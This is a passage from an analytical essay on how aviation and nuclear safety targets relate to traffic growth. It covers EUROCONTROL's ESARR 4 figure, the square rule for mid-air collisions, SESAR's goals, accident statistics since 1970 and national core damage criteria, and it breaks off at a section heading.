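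The way EUROCONTROL derived its targets gives Brooker's position some support. Accident records reflect the safety nets in use at the time. If warnings prevented some collisions, those collisions are missing from the records, and the target is lower as a result. A designer who has to meet that target without counting the warnings faces a stricter test than the no-increase objective implies. For example, if safety nets stop nine out of ten collisions that would otherwise happen, a system that exactly matches the past record with its safety nets would have ten times as many collisions as the target allows without them.

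EUROCONTROL's draft annex listed the hidden effect of safety nets on accident trends as a point for discussion, and gave the introduction of ACAS as one possible reason for the fall in British near-misses. If that is the reason, the annex's target for mid-air collisions already includes some of the benefit of ACAS.

Leaving safety nets out still makes sense as a way to keep a reserve for when a warning fails or a crew doesn't follow it. If planners count on warnings to meet the target, they can put more aircraft into the same airspace until only the warnings keep the risk acceptable. But a regulator who wants such a reserve could set its size openly. Under EUROCONTROL's policy, nobody chose the size and few could estimate it, because it depends on how many collisions the safety nets happened to prevent during the years of the accident record.

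A broader critique, *Air traffic management accident risk, part 2*, called ESARR 4 and its supporting documents defective. It argued that they left responsibilities unclear, claimed more for their methods than the evidence supported, and drew scarce resources away from real safety improvements. It recommended proven, practical methods of assessment instead. EUROCONTROL had conceded some of this in its 2005 explanatory material, which accepted that nobody could show in advance, with numbers, that good training or careful software development would meet a numerical target, and that regulators would have to rely on professional judgement and later experience.

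### The figure's standing in European rules

ESARR 4 was a requirement of EUROCONTROL, which is not an EU body. It applied to all providers of air traffic management, except military units that control only military aircraft in separate airspace. Providers had to assess the risks whenever they changed their systems and keep those risks within levels approved by a national authority.

The EU has its own rules on such changes. *Comment-Response Document 2014-13*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), lists three EU regulations that a revision of these rules would affect. The revision was meant to harmonise, clarify and improve the existing rules, according to EASA's *Assessment of changes to functional systems by service providers* (2015). The EU also has a performance scheme for air traffic management. One of its safety indicators, covered in EASA's *Maintenance of the acceptable means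 of compliance and guidance material* (2015), concerns the use of a EUROCONTROL tool that grades the severity of reported incidents. Meeting that indicator would not show that a country meets the 1.55 figure, because the indicator does not limit accidents per flight hour. The figure's inclusion in ESARR 4 also does not by itself make it a limit in EU law.

In 2024, the aviation safety website SKYbrary still gave 1.55 as the European figure, though EUROCONTROL had calculated it for 2015. A regulator who keeps using it while traffic grows is applying a constant-rate rule, even though EUROCONTROL derived the figure from a constant-total rule.

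## Why do mid-air collisions call for more than proportional improvement?

The European targets tighten in proportion to forecast traffic growth. The same cut per flight would also keep the number of mid-air collisions level, but it is much harder to achieve because a collision involves two aircraft. Each extra flight adds its own risk and also raises the risk for every other flight in the area.

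### Counting pairs

Ten aircraft in the same airspace form 45 pairs. Twenty form 190, just over four times as many. In general, N aircraft form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to N²/2 when N is large.

If the aircraft fly independently of each other, encounters grow in step with pairs. An encounter here means that two aircraft come close enough for someone to have to keep them apart. Suppose each encounter has the same small chance p of ending in a collision, and traffic in the same airspace grows by a factor k. Then:

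collisions per year are proportional to p × k²

collisions per flight are proportional to p × k

If traffic doubles and p stays the same, collisions quadruple and the risk on each flight doubles. The risk of an engine failure or a bad landing on each flight does not rise with traffic in this way. Even a regulator who cared only about the risk to each passenger would therefore have to respond to traffic growth.

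To hold the yearly total constant, p must fall to 1/k² of its old value, which reduces the collision rate per flight to 1/k of its old value. If traffic doubles, the chance of collision per encounter must fall to a quarter, which halves the rate per flight. If traffic grows by 4.8% a year, the chance per encounter must fall by about 9% a year and the rate per flight by 4.6%.

The square comes from counting pairs, which isn't specific to aviation, so it could also matter for AI systems that interact with each other.

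### Which rate must fall fourfold?

Victor Aguado, then EUROCONTROL's director general, used the square rule in an article for the magazine Airline Business about the recovery of traffic in 2004. He wrote that risk quadruples when traffic doubles and increases ninefold when it triples. To keep the number of accidents and incidents from rising, he argued, "the underlying rate" had to be divided by four or nine.

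This is true if the underlying rate is the chance of collision per encounter, but not if it is the accident rate per flight, which is how most readers would understand "rate". In its draft annex on navigation targets, EUROCONTROL said the same objective requires accident rates to fall in proportion to traffic growth, which is correct for rates per flight. Aguado also applied the rule to accidents and incidents in general, although many of them involve only one aircraft.

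SESAR, the European Union's programme to modernise air traffic management, had goals that fit the same pattern. Brooker (2007), in *SESAR's ATM Target Concept*, listed them as three times the safety with 73% more capacity by 2020, and ten times the safety with three times the capacity in the longer term. Both safety multiples are close to the square of the corresponding capacity multiple, since 1.73 squared is 3.0 and 3 squared is 9.

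The table shows what would happen to the yearly number of collisions under each statement, as a percentage of the number at the start.

| Statement | Traffic multiplied by | Rate divided by | Collisions if the rate is per flight | Collisions if the rate is per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguado, doubled traffic | 2 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Aguado, tripled traffic | 3 | 9 | 33% | 100% |
| SESAR, 2020 | 1.73 | 3 | 58% | 100% |
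| SESAR, longer term | 3 | 10 | 30% | 90% |

All four statements hold the total constant, or nearly so, if we read them per encounter. If we read them per flight, they would cut the total by 42% to 70%, which is a falling-total rule.

SESAR's planners nevertheless set a safety target per flight. The European Commission's *European Air Traffic Management Master Plan* (2009) has a table of targets for 2020, measured from 2005. One row allows no increase in the yearly number of accidents and serious incidents caused by air traffic management. The next requires the safety level "per flight" to improve threefold. Flights were expected to rise from 9.2 million to 16 million, so a 1.7-fold improvement per flight would have satisfied the first row. The planners do not seem to have chosen the stricter figure as a margin. Fowler, Perrin and Pierce wrote in *2020 Foresight*, an article on how to assess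 SESAR's safety, that for most types of accident the risk per flight had to fall threefold, "i.e. the square of the traffic increase".

Their sentence can be defended if it compares the permitted risk per flight with what that risk would become without any improvement. If nobody improved the system, 1.7 times the traffic would raise each flight's collision risk by a factor of 1.7. Holding the total constant means cutting that risk to 1/1.7 of its original level. The raised level is 2.9 times the permitted one, so the risk per flight must fall about threefold from what it would otherwise have become. The Commission's table can't be read this way, because it compares 2020 with 2005.

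Fowler and colleagues model air traffic management as a series of barriers that filter out hazards which exist as soon as aircraft fly. With 1.7 times the traffic, each flight brings 1.7 times as many potential conflicts to the barriers, and the barriers may let through only about a third as large a share of them as before. The factor of three is therefore correct as a requirement on the barriers. An engineer who took it as a limit on accidents per flight, and then also allowed for the extra conflicts, would require barriers five times as good.

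### Routes, flight levels and sectors

The derivation assumes that aircraft move independently through one shared space, but controlled aircraft do not. Brooker describes how controllers note the time and height at which each flight will cross fixed points on its route. If two flights are due at the same point at the same time and height, the controller delays one, changes its height or reroutes it.

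Separating aircraft by height and route makes collisions far rarer, but it doesn't by itself stop the number of possible collisions from growing with the square of traffic. Suppose 100 aircraft are spread evenly over ten flight levels, and only aircraft at the same level can meet. They form 450 pairs, compared with 4,950 if they all shared one level. With 200 aircraft on the same ten levels, there are 1,900 pairs, about four times as many. If the extra 100 aircraft get ten new levels of their own, the number of pairs only doubles, to 900. Height separation and routes therefore weaken the square rule only when planners add levels or routes as traffic grows.

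Limits on traffic can have a similar effect. Each controller looks after a block of airspace called a sector, and Brooker points out that the system's throughput depends on how fast controllers can handle the aircraft passing through. If a full sector forces extra flights into quieter hours or emptier airspace, the number of pairs grows more slowly than the square of traffic. But the Commission's plan describes adding sectors and staff as the traditional response to growth. When planners split a busy sector in two, each controller may watch no more aircraft than before, but the aircraft are still packed more closely.

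The SESAR Consortium's *The ATM Target Concept* (2007) would let airlines fly their preferred paths without fixed routes in most airspace. This would bring real traffic closer to the independent movement that the rule assumes, and could increase the number of encounters. Software would also compare the planned paths and find conflicts much earlier than controllers could, and closely spaced separate routes would remain available near busy airports. These two measures should reduce either the number of encounters or the chance that an encounter goes wrong.

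The rule also exaggerates the overall improvement needed, because some of the accidents that air traffic management contributes to involve only one aircraft, such as a flight into a hillside. The accident counts and shares in EUROCONTROL's draft annex suggest that about 68% of the fatal accidents directly due to air traffic management involve a second aircraft, through collision or wake turbulence. If these two-aircraft accidents grow with the square of traffic and the rest grow in proportion to it, doubled traffic would multiply the total by about 3.4 instead of 4. For SESAR's 73% growth, the factor would be 2.6 instead of 3. These figures are rough because the accident numbers are small.

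Collisions could grow faster than the square of traffic. Brooker classified 117 British near-miss reports by their immediate cause and found that about nine in ten began with a mistake by a controller or pilot. Equipment was involved in three at most. He suggests that a controller may issue a bad instruction because they are attending to another conflict. If busier controllers make more mistakes, p rises with traffic, as the number of pairs does.

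### Near misses over Britain

Actual collisions are too rare to show which effect is larger. EUROCONTROL counted 26 years between Europe's collisions at Zagreb in 1976 and Überlingen in 2002. According to Aguado, traffic roughly tripled over a similar period. Two accidents cannot show whether the risk grew in proportion to traffic, to the square of traffic, or to neither.

Near misses are more common than collisions. Britain recorded 1,260 involving commercial aircraft between 1990 and 2003, and EUROCONTROL found that the number per flight hour fell by about 4.5% a year, or 45% over 13 years.

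European traffic grew by about 3.7% a year over roughly the same period. If British flying grew at that pace, it increased by 60% and the yearly number of near misses fell by about 12%, slightly more than the constant-total test requires.

Under the square rule, the near-miss rate per flight hour should have risen by 60% if the system had not improved. It fell by 45%. If encounters grew with the square of traffic, the chance that an encounter became a near miss fell by about two thirds, or 8% a year. ACAS warnings could explain part of that large improvement. But the data would also fit a smaller improvement if routes, flight levels and sector limits made encounters grow more slowly than the square of traffic.

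Officials may also have begun to classify events differently when a cockpit warning had prevented a collision, a possibility EUROCONTROL mentioned. The total includes near misses that reviewers judged to have carried no risk of collision, so it could fall even if the number of dangerous ones stayed the same. The British figures are good evidence that traffic can grow without more near misses, but nobody counted the encounters, so the figures are of little use for testing the square rule.

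### From a factor of ten to no number

ACARE (2002), the EU's advisory council on aeronautics research, had looked at the same threefold growth in traffic and used a target of an 80% lower accident rate, a fivefold improvement. The target covered accidents of all kinds to commercial aeroplanes. ACARE wanted research to ensure that the number of these accidents in Europe did not increase, but a fivefold improvement in the rate, with three times the traffic, would cut the number by 40%.

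Jacques Barrot, a vice-president of the European Commission, stated the tenfold goal in November 2005 when he announced the contract for SESAR's first phase. The Commission called it part of a "political vision", so it may be close to nine only by coincidence. The Commission did not specify what had to become ten times safer. In 2007 the consortium of airlines, airports, manufacturers and air traffic services that was designing the system still listed its safety target for 2020 as "not defined". It recorded only expectations of a threefold improvement by 2020 and a tenfold improvement in the long term.

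The consortium put the current rate of accidents due to air traffic management at 1.5 per 100 million flight hours, close to the ESARR 4 limit. But it refused to divide that figure into targets for parts of the system until experts agreed on how incidents lead to accidents.

In November 2008 the Commission restated the aim for 2020 without a factor, saying only that the total number of accidents and serious incidents caused by air traffic management should not increase despite traffic growth. The threefold figure remained in the table of targets that EU transport ministers endorsed the following March. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the public-private partnership that runs the programme, still said on its website that it aimed to improve safety "by a factor of ten" while traffic tripled.

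Eric Perrin, who led EUROCONTROL's safety team for SESAR and was one of Fowler's co-authors, told Airport Technology that there had been "a long debate" about what the tenfold target meant. He said it meant a lower risk of collisions, runway incursions and controlled flight into terrain, not a tenth as many accidents, and that the design target was to keep the number of accidents the same as traffic grew. If traffic tripled, a tenfold cut in the risk per encounter would do this for collisions between aircraft, because encounters rise with the square of traffic. A threefold cut in the risk per flight would be enough for controlled flight into terrain, which rises only in proportion to traffic.

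The SESAR Joint Undertaking later worded the target more clearly. The risk per flight hour must fall enough that the yearly number of fatal accidents to which air traffic management contributes does not increase, "irrespective of traffic growth". This is a constant-total rule, and the yearly total is the right quantity to limit. The rule also protects the target from forecast errors, which squaring the growth factor magnifies. The consortium had worked with unconstrained demand of 18 million flights in 2020, while the 2009 plan assumed 16 million. The squared growth factors are 3.8 and 3.0 respectively.

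The new wording is narrower in one respect, because it covers only fatal accidents, while the Commission's 2008 version covered accidents and serious incidents. Serious incidents could therefore multiply for years before anyone could show that the target had been missed.

The latest plan, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), is more loosely worded. It calls for the design of the future system to "continuously improve safety levels" as air traffic grows and gets harder to handle. This ambition includes no factor and no limit on the total, and the plan does not define a safety level. If the phrase means the accident rate per flight, any reduction in that rate would satisfy it.

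The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects commercial flights in Europe to rise by 57% to about 16 million in 2050. The 2009 plan expected roughly that many by 2020. To keep the number of collisions a year constant, the collision rate per flight would have to fall by 36%, which under the square rule means cutting the chance of collision per encounter by 59%. If the rate per flight fell by only 10%, each flight would be safer, but Europe could expect 41% more collisions a year.

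## Did aviation accidents stay level while traffic grew?

Fatal accidents and deaths fell between 1970 and 2019, even as yearly flights worldwide quadrupled from 9.4 million to 39.2 million. But growth-based targets probably explain only a small part of the improvement. The best-known safety limit in aircraft design does not depend on traffic, and European traffic grew so slowly that the 2015 target was stricter than its purpose required.

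### Flights and deaths since 1970

The departures in the table are ICAO statistics reposted in IndexMundi's *World* and, from 2021, IATA's flight counts. The accident counts come from *Flying safer than ever* by Hayes, of the aviation data firm Cirium, and cover accidents that killed passengers. MIT professor Arnold Barnett estimated the number of passenger boardings per passenger death, and MIT News' *Study* lists his results. His periods start two years before each decade, and the last one is 2018–2022. Dividing the average number of passengers by Barnett's estimate gives the approximate deaths per year in the last column.

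| Decade | Departures a year (millions) | Fatal passenger accidents a year | Fatal passenger accidents per million departures | Boardings per death | Deaths a year, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 9.7 | – | – | 350,000 | 1,200 |
| 1980s | 11.9 | – | – | 750,000 | 950 |
| 1990s | 17.4 | 20–30 | 1.1–1.7 | 1.3 million | 900 |
| 2000s | 23.7 | 14.7 | 0.62 | 2.7 million | 660 |
| 2010s | 33.5 | 8.6 | 0.26 | 7.9 million | 380 |
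| 2020–2024 | 30.9 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 13.7 million | 260 |

Deaths fell only slowly until the 1990s, so for about 20 years aviation nearly met a constant-total rule, though it had not adopted one. Deaths then fell by more than half. Hayes gives 680 passenger deaths a year for the 2000s, 304 for the 2010s and 137 for 2020–2024. The 2020–2024 figure is well below the table's 260, partly because Barnett's final period includes 2018, a bad year.

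Passenger numbers grew by about 5% a year between Barnett's first period and 2008–2017. Deaths would have stayed level if the risk per boarding had fallen at about the same rate, but Barnett puts the actual fall at about 7% a year. Over four decades, this difference cut yearly deaths by about two thirds.

Lundberg's goal for 1980 allowed 450 deaths, and the actual toll around that year was about twice as high. For 2010 he would have allowed between 625 and 1,000, but the toll had dropped to about 380, below even his original ceiling of 400.

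The required improvement in safety depends heavily on whether exposure is measured in flights or passengers. Flights quadrupled between 1970 and 2019, but aircraft also became larger and fuller, so the number of passengers rose almost fifteenfold. Keeping fatal accidents level over that period required a 76% cut in the rate per flight, while keeping deaths level required a 93% cut in the risk per passenger.

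### What one bad year changes

In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The crash accounts for most of that year's deaths in ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, though the report also shows fewer accidents on more flights. The next table compares ICAO's figures with those in IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) and Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). ICAO's death count includes people on the ground, while the other two cover only people on board.

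| Source | Fatal accidents, 2024 | Fatal accidents, 2025 | Deaths, 2024 | Deaths, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 10 | 4 | 296 | 387 |
| IATA | 7 | 8 | 244 | 394 |
| Flight Safety Foundation | 15 | 12 | 268 | 420 |

ICAO, the Flight Safety Foundation and Airbus all report that deaths rose, but they differ on whether fatal accidents rose or fell. ICAO covers scheduled flights by aeroplanes over 5.7 tonnes, while the Flight Safety Foundation covers every type of airliner certified for more than 14 passengers, including those that carry cargo. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers only large jets and reports three fatal accidents for 2025. It leaves out the Air India crash because investigators have not yet settled the cause. A regulator who wants to hold a total constant therefore has to define what counts towards it first and keep that definition.

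The Flight Safety Foundation counted an average of 173 deaths a year among people on board airliners from 2020 to 2024. The 2025 figure was 2.4 times as high, but would have been 179 without the Air India crash. Including 2025 in IATA's figures raises the average since 2021 by a third, from 149 deaths a year to 198, but raises the average since 2016 by only about 11%, from 187 to 208.

A good year can be just as misleading. International Airport Review (2018) reported 44 deaths in 2017 and called it the safest year ever for commercial aviation. Aviation Week's *Aviation Safety Network reports increase in fatal air accidents* (2019) gave 556 deaths for 2018, more than twelve times as many, although fatal accidents rose only from 10 to 15. The number of fatal accidents is steadier than the number of deaths, but it also varies by chance. If six fatal accidents are expected each year, most years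 will have between 2 and 11.

Fatal accidents have kept falling in recent years. IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, put the rate at one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026). The rate fell by about 5% a year, faster than traffic grew.

The rate of all accidents, most of which kill nobody, has fallen more slowly. IATA's five-year average fell from 1.36 accidents per million flights in 2016–2020 to 1.27 in 2021–2025, or about 1.4% a year. Airbus expects passenger traffic to grow by about 3.6% a year in the long term. Even if larger aircraft held the growth in flights to half that pace, total accidents would start to rise.

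### European traffic fell short of the forecasts

European air traffic management had a target calculated for 2015, so we can compare the forecast with actual traffic. The European Commission's 2009 plan put traffic at 9.2 million flights in 2005. EUROCONTROL's statistics show about 9.9 million in 2015, after the financial crisis had interrupted growth, an increase of about 8%, or 0.7% a year.

EUROCONTROL's lowest scenario for national targets assumed traffic growth of 2.5% a year. The main documents don't give the growth rate behind the European figure of 1.55, so the table applies the published scenarios to the 9.2 million flights of 2005. The 5.3% scenario comes from the draft annex on navigation targets. The last column compares the number of accidents that a target based on each scenario would have permitted at the actual level of traffic with the number that planners meant to permit.

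| Assumed growth per year | Flights expected in 2015 (millions) | Permitted accidents at actual traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 11.8 | 84% of the intended number |
| 3.6% | 13.1 | 76% |
| 4.7% | 14.6 | 68% |
| 5.3% | 15.4 | 64% |

A target meant to hold accidents level therefore required them to fall by between 16% and 36%, although no one had decided that it should. These figures are approximate because the main European target is per flight hour, and hours grow faster than flights if flights get longer.

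Planners who expected 3.6% annual growth would have asked for a 30% cut in the accident rate between 2005 and 2015, when a 7% cut would have kept the total number of accidents level. Passengers gained from this mistake if the extra improvement was inexpensive, but if it meant delaying useful changes or buying expensive equipment, airlines and passengers were burdened for the sake of safety that the ministers had not asked for. A forecast that is too low lets accidents rise, so a planner who cares most about safety will still prefer to guess high.

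The shortfall also delays the point at which the unchanged figure of 1.55 permits more accidents than intended. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects flights to rise 57% to 16 million in 2050, which implies a starting level of about 10.2 million. If growth from there is steady, Europe would not reach 13.1 million flights, the 2015 forecast in the 3.6% scenario, until the late 2030s. Keeping the old figure has therefore probably not loosened the original objective so far.

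World departures fell by 48% in 2020 because of the pandemic. Under a rule that raised the permitted accident rate when traffic fell and lowered it when traffic grew, each flight could have been almost twice as dangerous that year as in 2019. The accident rate reported by IATA did rise, from 1.15 to 1.51 per million flights, and the rule would have allowed this. A constant-total rule should therefore let the permitted rate fall but not rise.

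### Too few European accidents to judge

The European objective covered accidents to which air traffic management contributed, which are so rare that it is hard to tell from the record whether the objective was met. Two of the worst happened soon after ministers adopted the strategy. A runway collision at Milan's Linate airport killed 118 people in 2001, and a mid-air collision at Überlingen killed 71 in 2002.

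No airliners collided in mid-air over Europe between the Überlingen collision in 2002 and the end of 2025. This is encouraging but only weak evidence that safety improved. The previous gap, between Zagreb and Überlingen, was 26 years. If such collisions happen once every 26 years on average, there is a 41% chance of none in 23 years, even with no improvement.

Counting non-fatal accidents doesn't help much. At 2003 traffic levels, the limit of 1.55 permits about two accidents in 12 years. Even if air traffic management exactly met the limit, there would be a 14% chance of no accidents in that time and a 14% chance of four or more.

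Accidents from all causes are also rare in Europe. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* reports three fatal accidents in more than 7.7 million European commercial air transport flights in 2024, with three deaths. EUROCONTROL used 2% as the share of accidents in general to which air traffic management directly contributed. If the same share applied to fatal accidents, and there were three a year, air traffic management would directly contribute to one about every 17 years.

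### Did the targets make flying safer?

The European target can't explain the worldwide improvement, because it covered only about 2% of accidents in one region. Even if air traffic managers had prevented them all, the worldwide total would hardly have changed. The wider goals of the late 1990s, such as the White House commission's goal of a fivefold cut, covered far more accidents and are a more plausible cause.

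But the improvement began long before those goals. Boeing's figures, cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, show more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures of commercial jets in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. The 1959 rate is unreliable because jets made few flights that year, but that can't explain so large a fall. By Barnett's estimates, the risk per boarding then roughly halved from one decade to the next until 1998–2007, and neither decline required a growth-based target.

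Between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017, the risk fell by a factor of 2.9, the largest improvement in the series. We would expect this if the goals of the late 1990s had worked, but also if airlines were replacing old aircraft with safer ones, and we can't tell from the dates which explanation is right.

Airbus sorts jets into four generations and finds large differences between them:

- From the second generation to the third, fatal cases of controlled flight into terrain fell by 87% per flight. Airbus credits electronic navigation displays and terrain warning systems.
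- From the third to the fourth, fatal accidents after a loss of control in flight fell by 91%. Airbus credits fly-by-wire, in which computers carry out the pilot's commands and can keep the aircraft within safe limits.
- Fatal accidents in which aircraft left the runway fell by 60% between the same two generations.

Over the last ten years, third-generation jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and fourth-generation jets had 0.04. Fourth-generation jets made 59% of flights in 2025. At those rates, the combined fleet would have about 0.08 fatal accidents per million flights, 42% fewer than if third-generation jets made every flight.

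Airbus has an interest in this explanation, since its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights. Newer jets may also be more common at rich airlines with better training and airports, which would exaggerate the effect of the technology. The comparison also can't separate out the effect of better engines, which arrived with the same aircraft. But the differences are large, and the technology came first. The third generation entered service in 1980 and the fourth in 1988, about a decade before the growth-based goals. Much of the safety of the 2010s therefore came from design decisions made in the 1970s and 1980s, a delay that Lundberg had described.

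India made collision warning equipment compulsory in response to a mid-air collision that killed 349 people near Delhi in 1996, not in response to a traffic forecast. The equipment has probably prevented collisions, as the British near-miss reports suggest, but it has limits. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The Flight Safety Foundation blames weaknesses in airspace design, oversight and risk management, including a failure to act on earlier warning signs. It also counts two accidents that year in which sudden manoeuvres after a collision warning seriously injured cabin crew.

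Technology can't be the whole explanation, because countries that can buy the same aircraft have very different safety records. Barnett divided the world into three groups by safety record. In 2018–2022, passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best. Grouping by safety record accounts for some of this gap, but its size suggests that training, maintenance and oversight matter a great deal. IATA found that airlines on its safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. This is weaker evidence that the audit improves safety, because the unregistered airlines mostly fly smaller turboprops.

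Accident investigation is the oldest of these methods, and Barnett lists America's National Transportation Safety Board among the likely reasons for progress. Lundberg seems to have been too pessimistic about what investigation could achieve, although nobody can separate its effect from that of new aircraft. It also depends on countries completing their investigations, and they have released final reports on only about 41% of the fatal airliner accidents of 2020–2024, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

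Growth-based goals may have helped by persuading governments and airlines to pay for these measures sooner. The 65% fall in the US fatal accident rate by 2007 fits this explanation. But there is reason to be cautious about crediting the goals, because airlines that were never subject to EUROCONTROL's calculation improved by more than it required. Its draft annex called for a 45% cut in permitted rates between 2004 and 2015. Worldwide, the rate of fatal passenger accidents fell by 59% between the 2000s and the 2010s, and most passenger flights were outside Europe.

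### One in a billion, whatever the traffic

The limit on catastrophic system failures in large aeroplanes is the clearest example of a target that isn't based on growth. Manufacturers must show that any failure condition that would probably destroy the aircraft or kill most of those on board is "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft, such as losing all control of the rudder, whatever combination of faults causes it.

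EASA's guidance on certifying large aeroplanes explains where the number comes from:

1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of these were due to failures in the aircraft's systems, which gives one per 10 million hours. New designs should do no worse.
3. An aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives one per billion hours for each.

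The number 100 is arbitrary, as the guidance states, but it lets engineers check one system without first adding up the risks of all the others.

None of these steps takes account of traffic. The certification figure only requires new aircraft to be as safe as the old ones. Lundberg's similar figure for structural fatigue did depend on expected traffic and would have had to fall as traffic grew.

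The FAA used the one-in-a-billion limit in its 1982 guidance and kept it when it revised that guidance in 2024. Over that time, world departures rose from 10.3 million to about 38 million a year. Because the limit is a constant rate, the number of catastrophic system failures it permits rises with traffic. If flights last two hours on average and every aircraft just meets the limit, that number rises from about two a year to almost eight.

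ICAO counted only four fatal accidents from all causes in 2025, about half the number that the limit would permit from system failures alone. One likely reason is that the rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so designers have to provide backups even where the probability limit alone wouldn't require them. Many aircraft also have fewer than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, or have most of them well below the limit.

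A regulator who repeated the derivation today would get a much stricter limit, even without considering traffic. Walsh's rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights is about one per 11 million hours, if flights last two hours. Taking 10% of that rate and dividing by 100 gives about one per 11 billion hours. Fatal accidents are not quite the same as the "serious accidents" in the original calculation, but this result is roughly ten times stricter than the current limit. Regulators have not changed the limit, but manufacturers and airlines have still made flying safer.

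## What core damage targets were set for new reactors, and who declined to tighten them?

Regulators have not tightened the limit on catastrophic aircraft failures since at least 1982. In nuclear power, by contrast, an international advisory group published a stricter core damage target for future reactors in 1988. Many countries now use the group's figure, often without making it binding, but US regulators refused to adopt it.

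The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) advises the head of the IAEA. For existing plants, its 1988 report, INSAG-3, set a target of less than about one severe core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Managing and containing such accidents should make large radioactive releases at least ten times rarer. For future plants, INSAG lowered the core damage target to one in 100,000 reactor-years.

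INSAG kept both core damage figures when it revised the report as the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-12, 1999). Neither figure was binding. The IAEA's governing board did not adopt the revision, and INSAG wrote that its principles were not regulatory requirements, though it expected national rules to reflect them in time. INSAG also worded the figure for future plants partly as a prediction, saying that designers who applied all its principles "could" achieve it.

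### From a number to "practical elimination"

In 1999 INSAG added the objective that designers of future plants should practically eliminate any accident sequence that could cause a large early release. Accidents in which the containment could still fail late should require only protective measures limited in area and time.

In *Development of safety principles for the design of future nuclear power plants* (1995), experts convened by the IAEA had already proposed that designers plan for severe accidents from the start, instead of treating them as beyond what a plant has to withstand. They hoped to reduce or even remove the need for prompt action outside the plant, such as evacuation. They left national authorities to decide how much radiation was acceptable.

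The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also set qualitative objectives rather than numerical targets. Its *Safety Objectives for New Power Reactors* (2009) called for new reactors to have a lower CDF than existing ones, "as far as reasonably achievable", and for the practical elimination of core melts with early or large releases. It defined an early release as one that leaves too little time for emergency measures outside the plant, and a large release as one that requires measures that authorities can't limit in area or time. After any other core melt, nobody should have to move away permanently, and only people in the immediate vicinity should need emergency evacuation.

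Under WENRA's definition, designers have practically eliminated an accident if it is physically impossible, or if they can be highly confident that it is extremely unlikely. They cannot show this with a calculated frequency below some cut-off alone. They must also show that they understand the physics of the accident, and add any reasonable feature that would lower the risk further. As written, this standard is harder to meet than a numerical target, but it is also vaguer, because WENRA did not specify how unlikely "extremely unlikely" is.

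WENRA's working group considered a common core damage frequency (CDF) target of 1 in 100,000 per year, which some member countries already used, but could not agree on it. Some countries thought existing reactors already met the figure, so it would be a weak target for new ones. Countries also calculate CDF differently, so the same number could mean different levels of safety.

After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the European Union added the qualitative aim of avoiding early or large releases to its nuclear safety directive (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026, *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*). The figure of 1 in 100,000 did not enter EU law.

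### Limits, targets and orientation values

The same numerical criterion can have very different legal force. *Challenges in the Application of Probabilistic Safety Goals for Nuclear Power Plants* (Holmberg and Knochenhauer, 2009) describes some criteria as legally strict, so a design that fails them has to change. Others are targets or orientation values, and the owner of a plant that misses one should consider improvements but may take their cost into account. Most countries used targets or orientation values.

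The table gives yearly frequencies per reactor from the 2026 survey by Gordon and colleagues. They label each criterion a limit or an objective, and the table lists the objectives as targets.

| Country | Core damage, existing plants | Core damage, new plants | Large release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1 in 10,000 (limit set by operators); 1 in 100,000 (target) | 1 in 100,000 (target) | 1 in 1 million (target) |
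| Finland | 1 in 100,000 (target) | 1 in 100,000 (binding limit) | 1 in 2 million (target for existing plants, binding limit for new) |
| France | No figure | 1 in 100,000 (orientation value) | New plants: practical elimination (target) |
| Hungary | 1 in 10,000 (binding limit) | 1 in 100,000 (binding limit) | Existing plants: 1 in 100,000; new: 1 in 1 million (binding limits) |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 (target) | Same as existing | 1 in 1 million (target) |
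| South Korea | 1 in 10,000 (target) | 1 in 100,000 (target) | Early releases, existing plants: 1 in 100,000; new: 1 in 1 million (targets) |
| Switzerland | 1 in 10,000 (binding limit); 1 in 100,000 (target) | None listed | Early releases, existing plants: 1 in 1 million (target) |
| United Kingdom | None | None | None; targets cover radiation doses and deaths |
| United States | 1 in 10,000 (target) | Same as existing | Early releases: 1 in 100,000 (target) |

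Gordon and colleagues list the French figure as a limit but also describe France's numbers as indicative, so the table treats it as an orientation value. Zheng and colleagues report that Japan is still discussing whether to adopt formal safety goals, so its figures are not fully settled either.

Like INSAG, Hungary and South Korea set a core damage figure ten times stricter for new plants than for existing ones. Finland uses the same figure for both but makes it binding only for new plants. The Netherlands, which is not in the table, has a limit of 1 in 1 million for both. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria.

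Britain has no core damage target. Its regulator instead sets an upper and a lower risk level for different kinds of harm. For a person living near a site, the levels are a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1 million chance of death per year. For accidents that kill 100 people, they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year. New facilities should at least meet the upper level. Operators must also by law reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Even if a plant already meets the lower level, they must make an improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

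INSAG's figure for future plants has nevertheless become common. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Structure and Application of High Level Safety Goals* (2011), a review by regulators, found that most countries applied a CDF of 1 in 100,000 and an LRF of 1 in 1 million to new reactors cooled by ordinary water, and that such criteria were generally not mandatory.

### Why the US Commission refused in 1990

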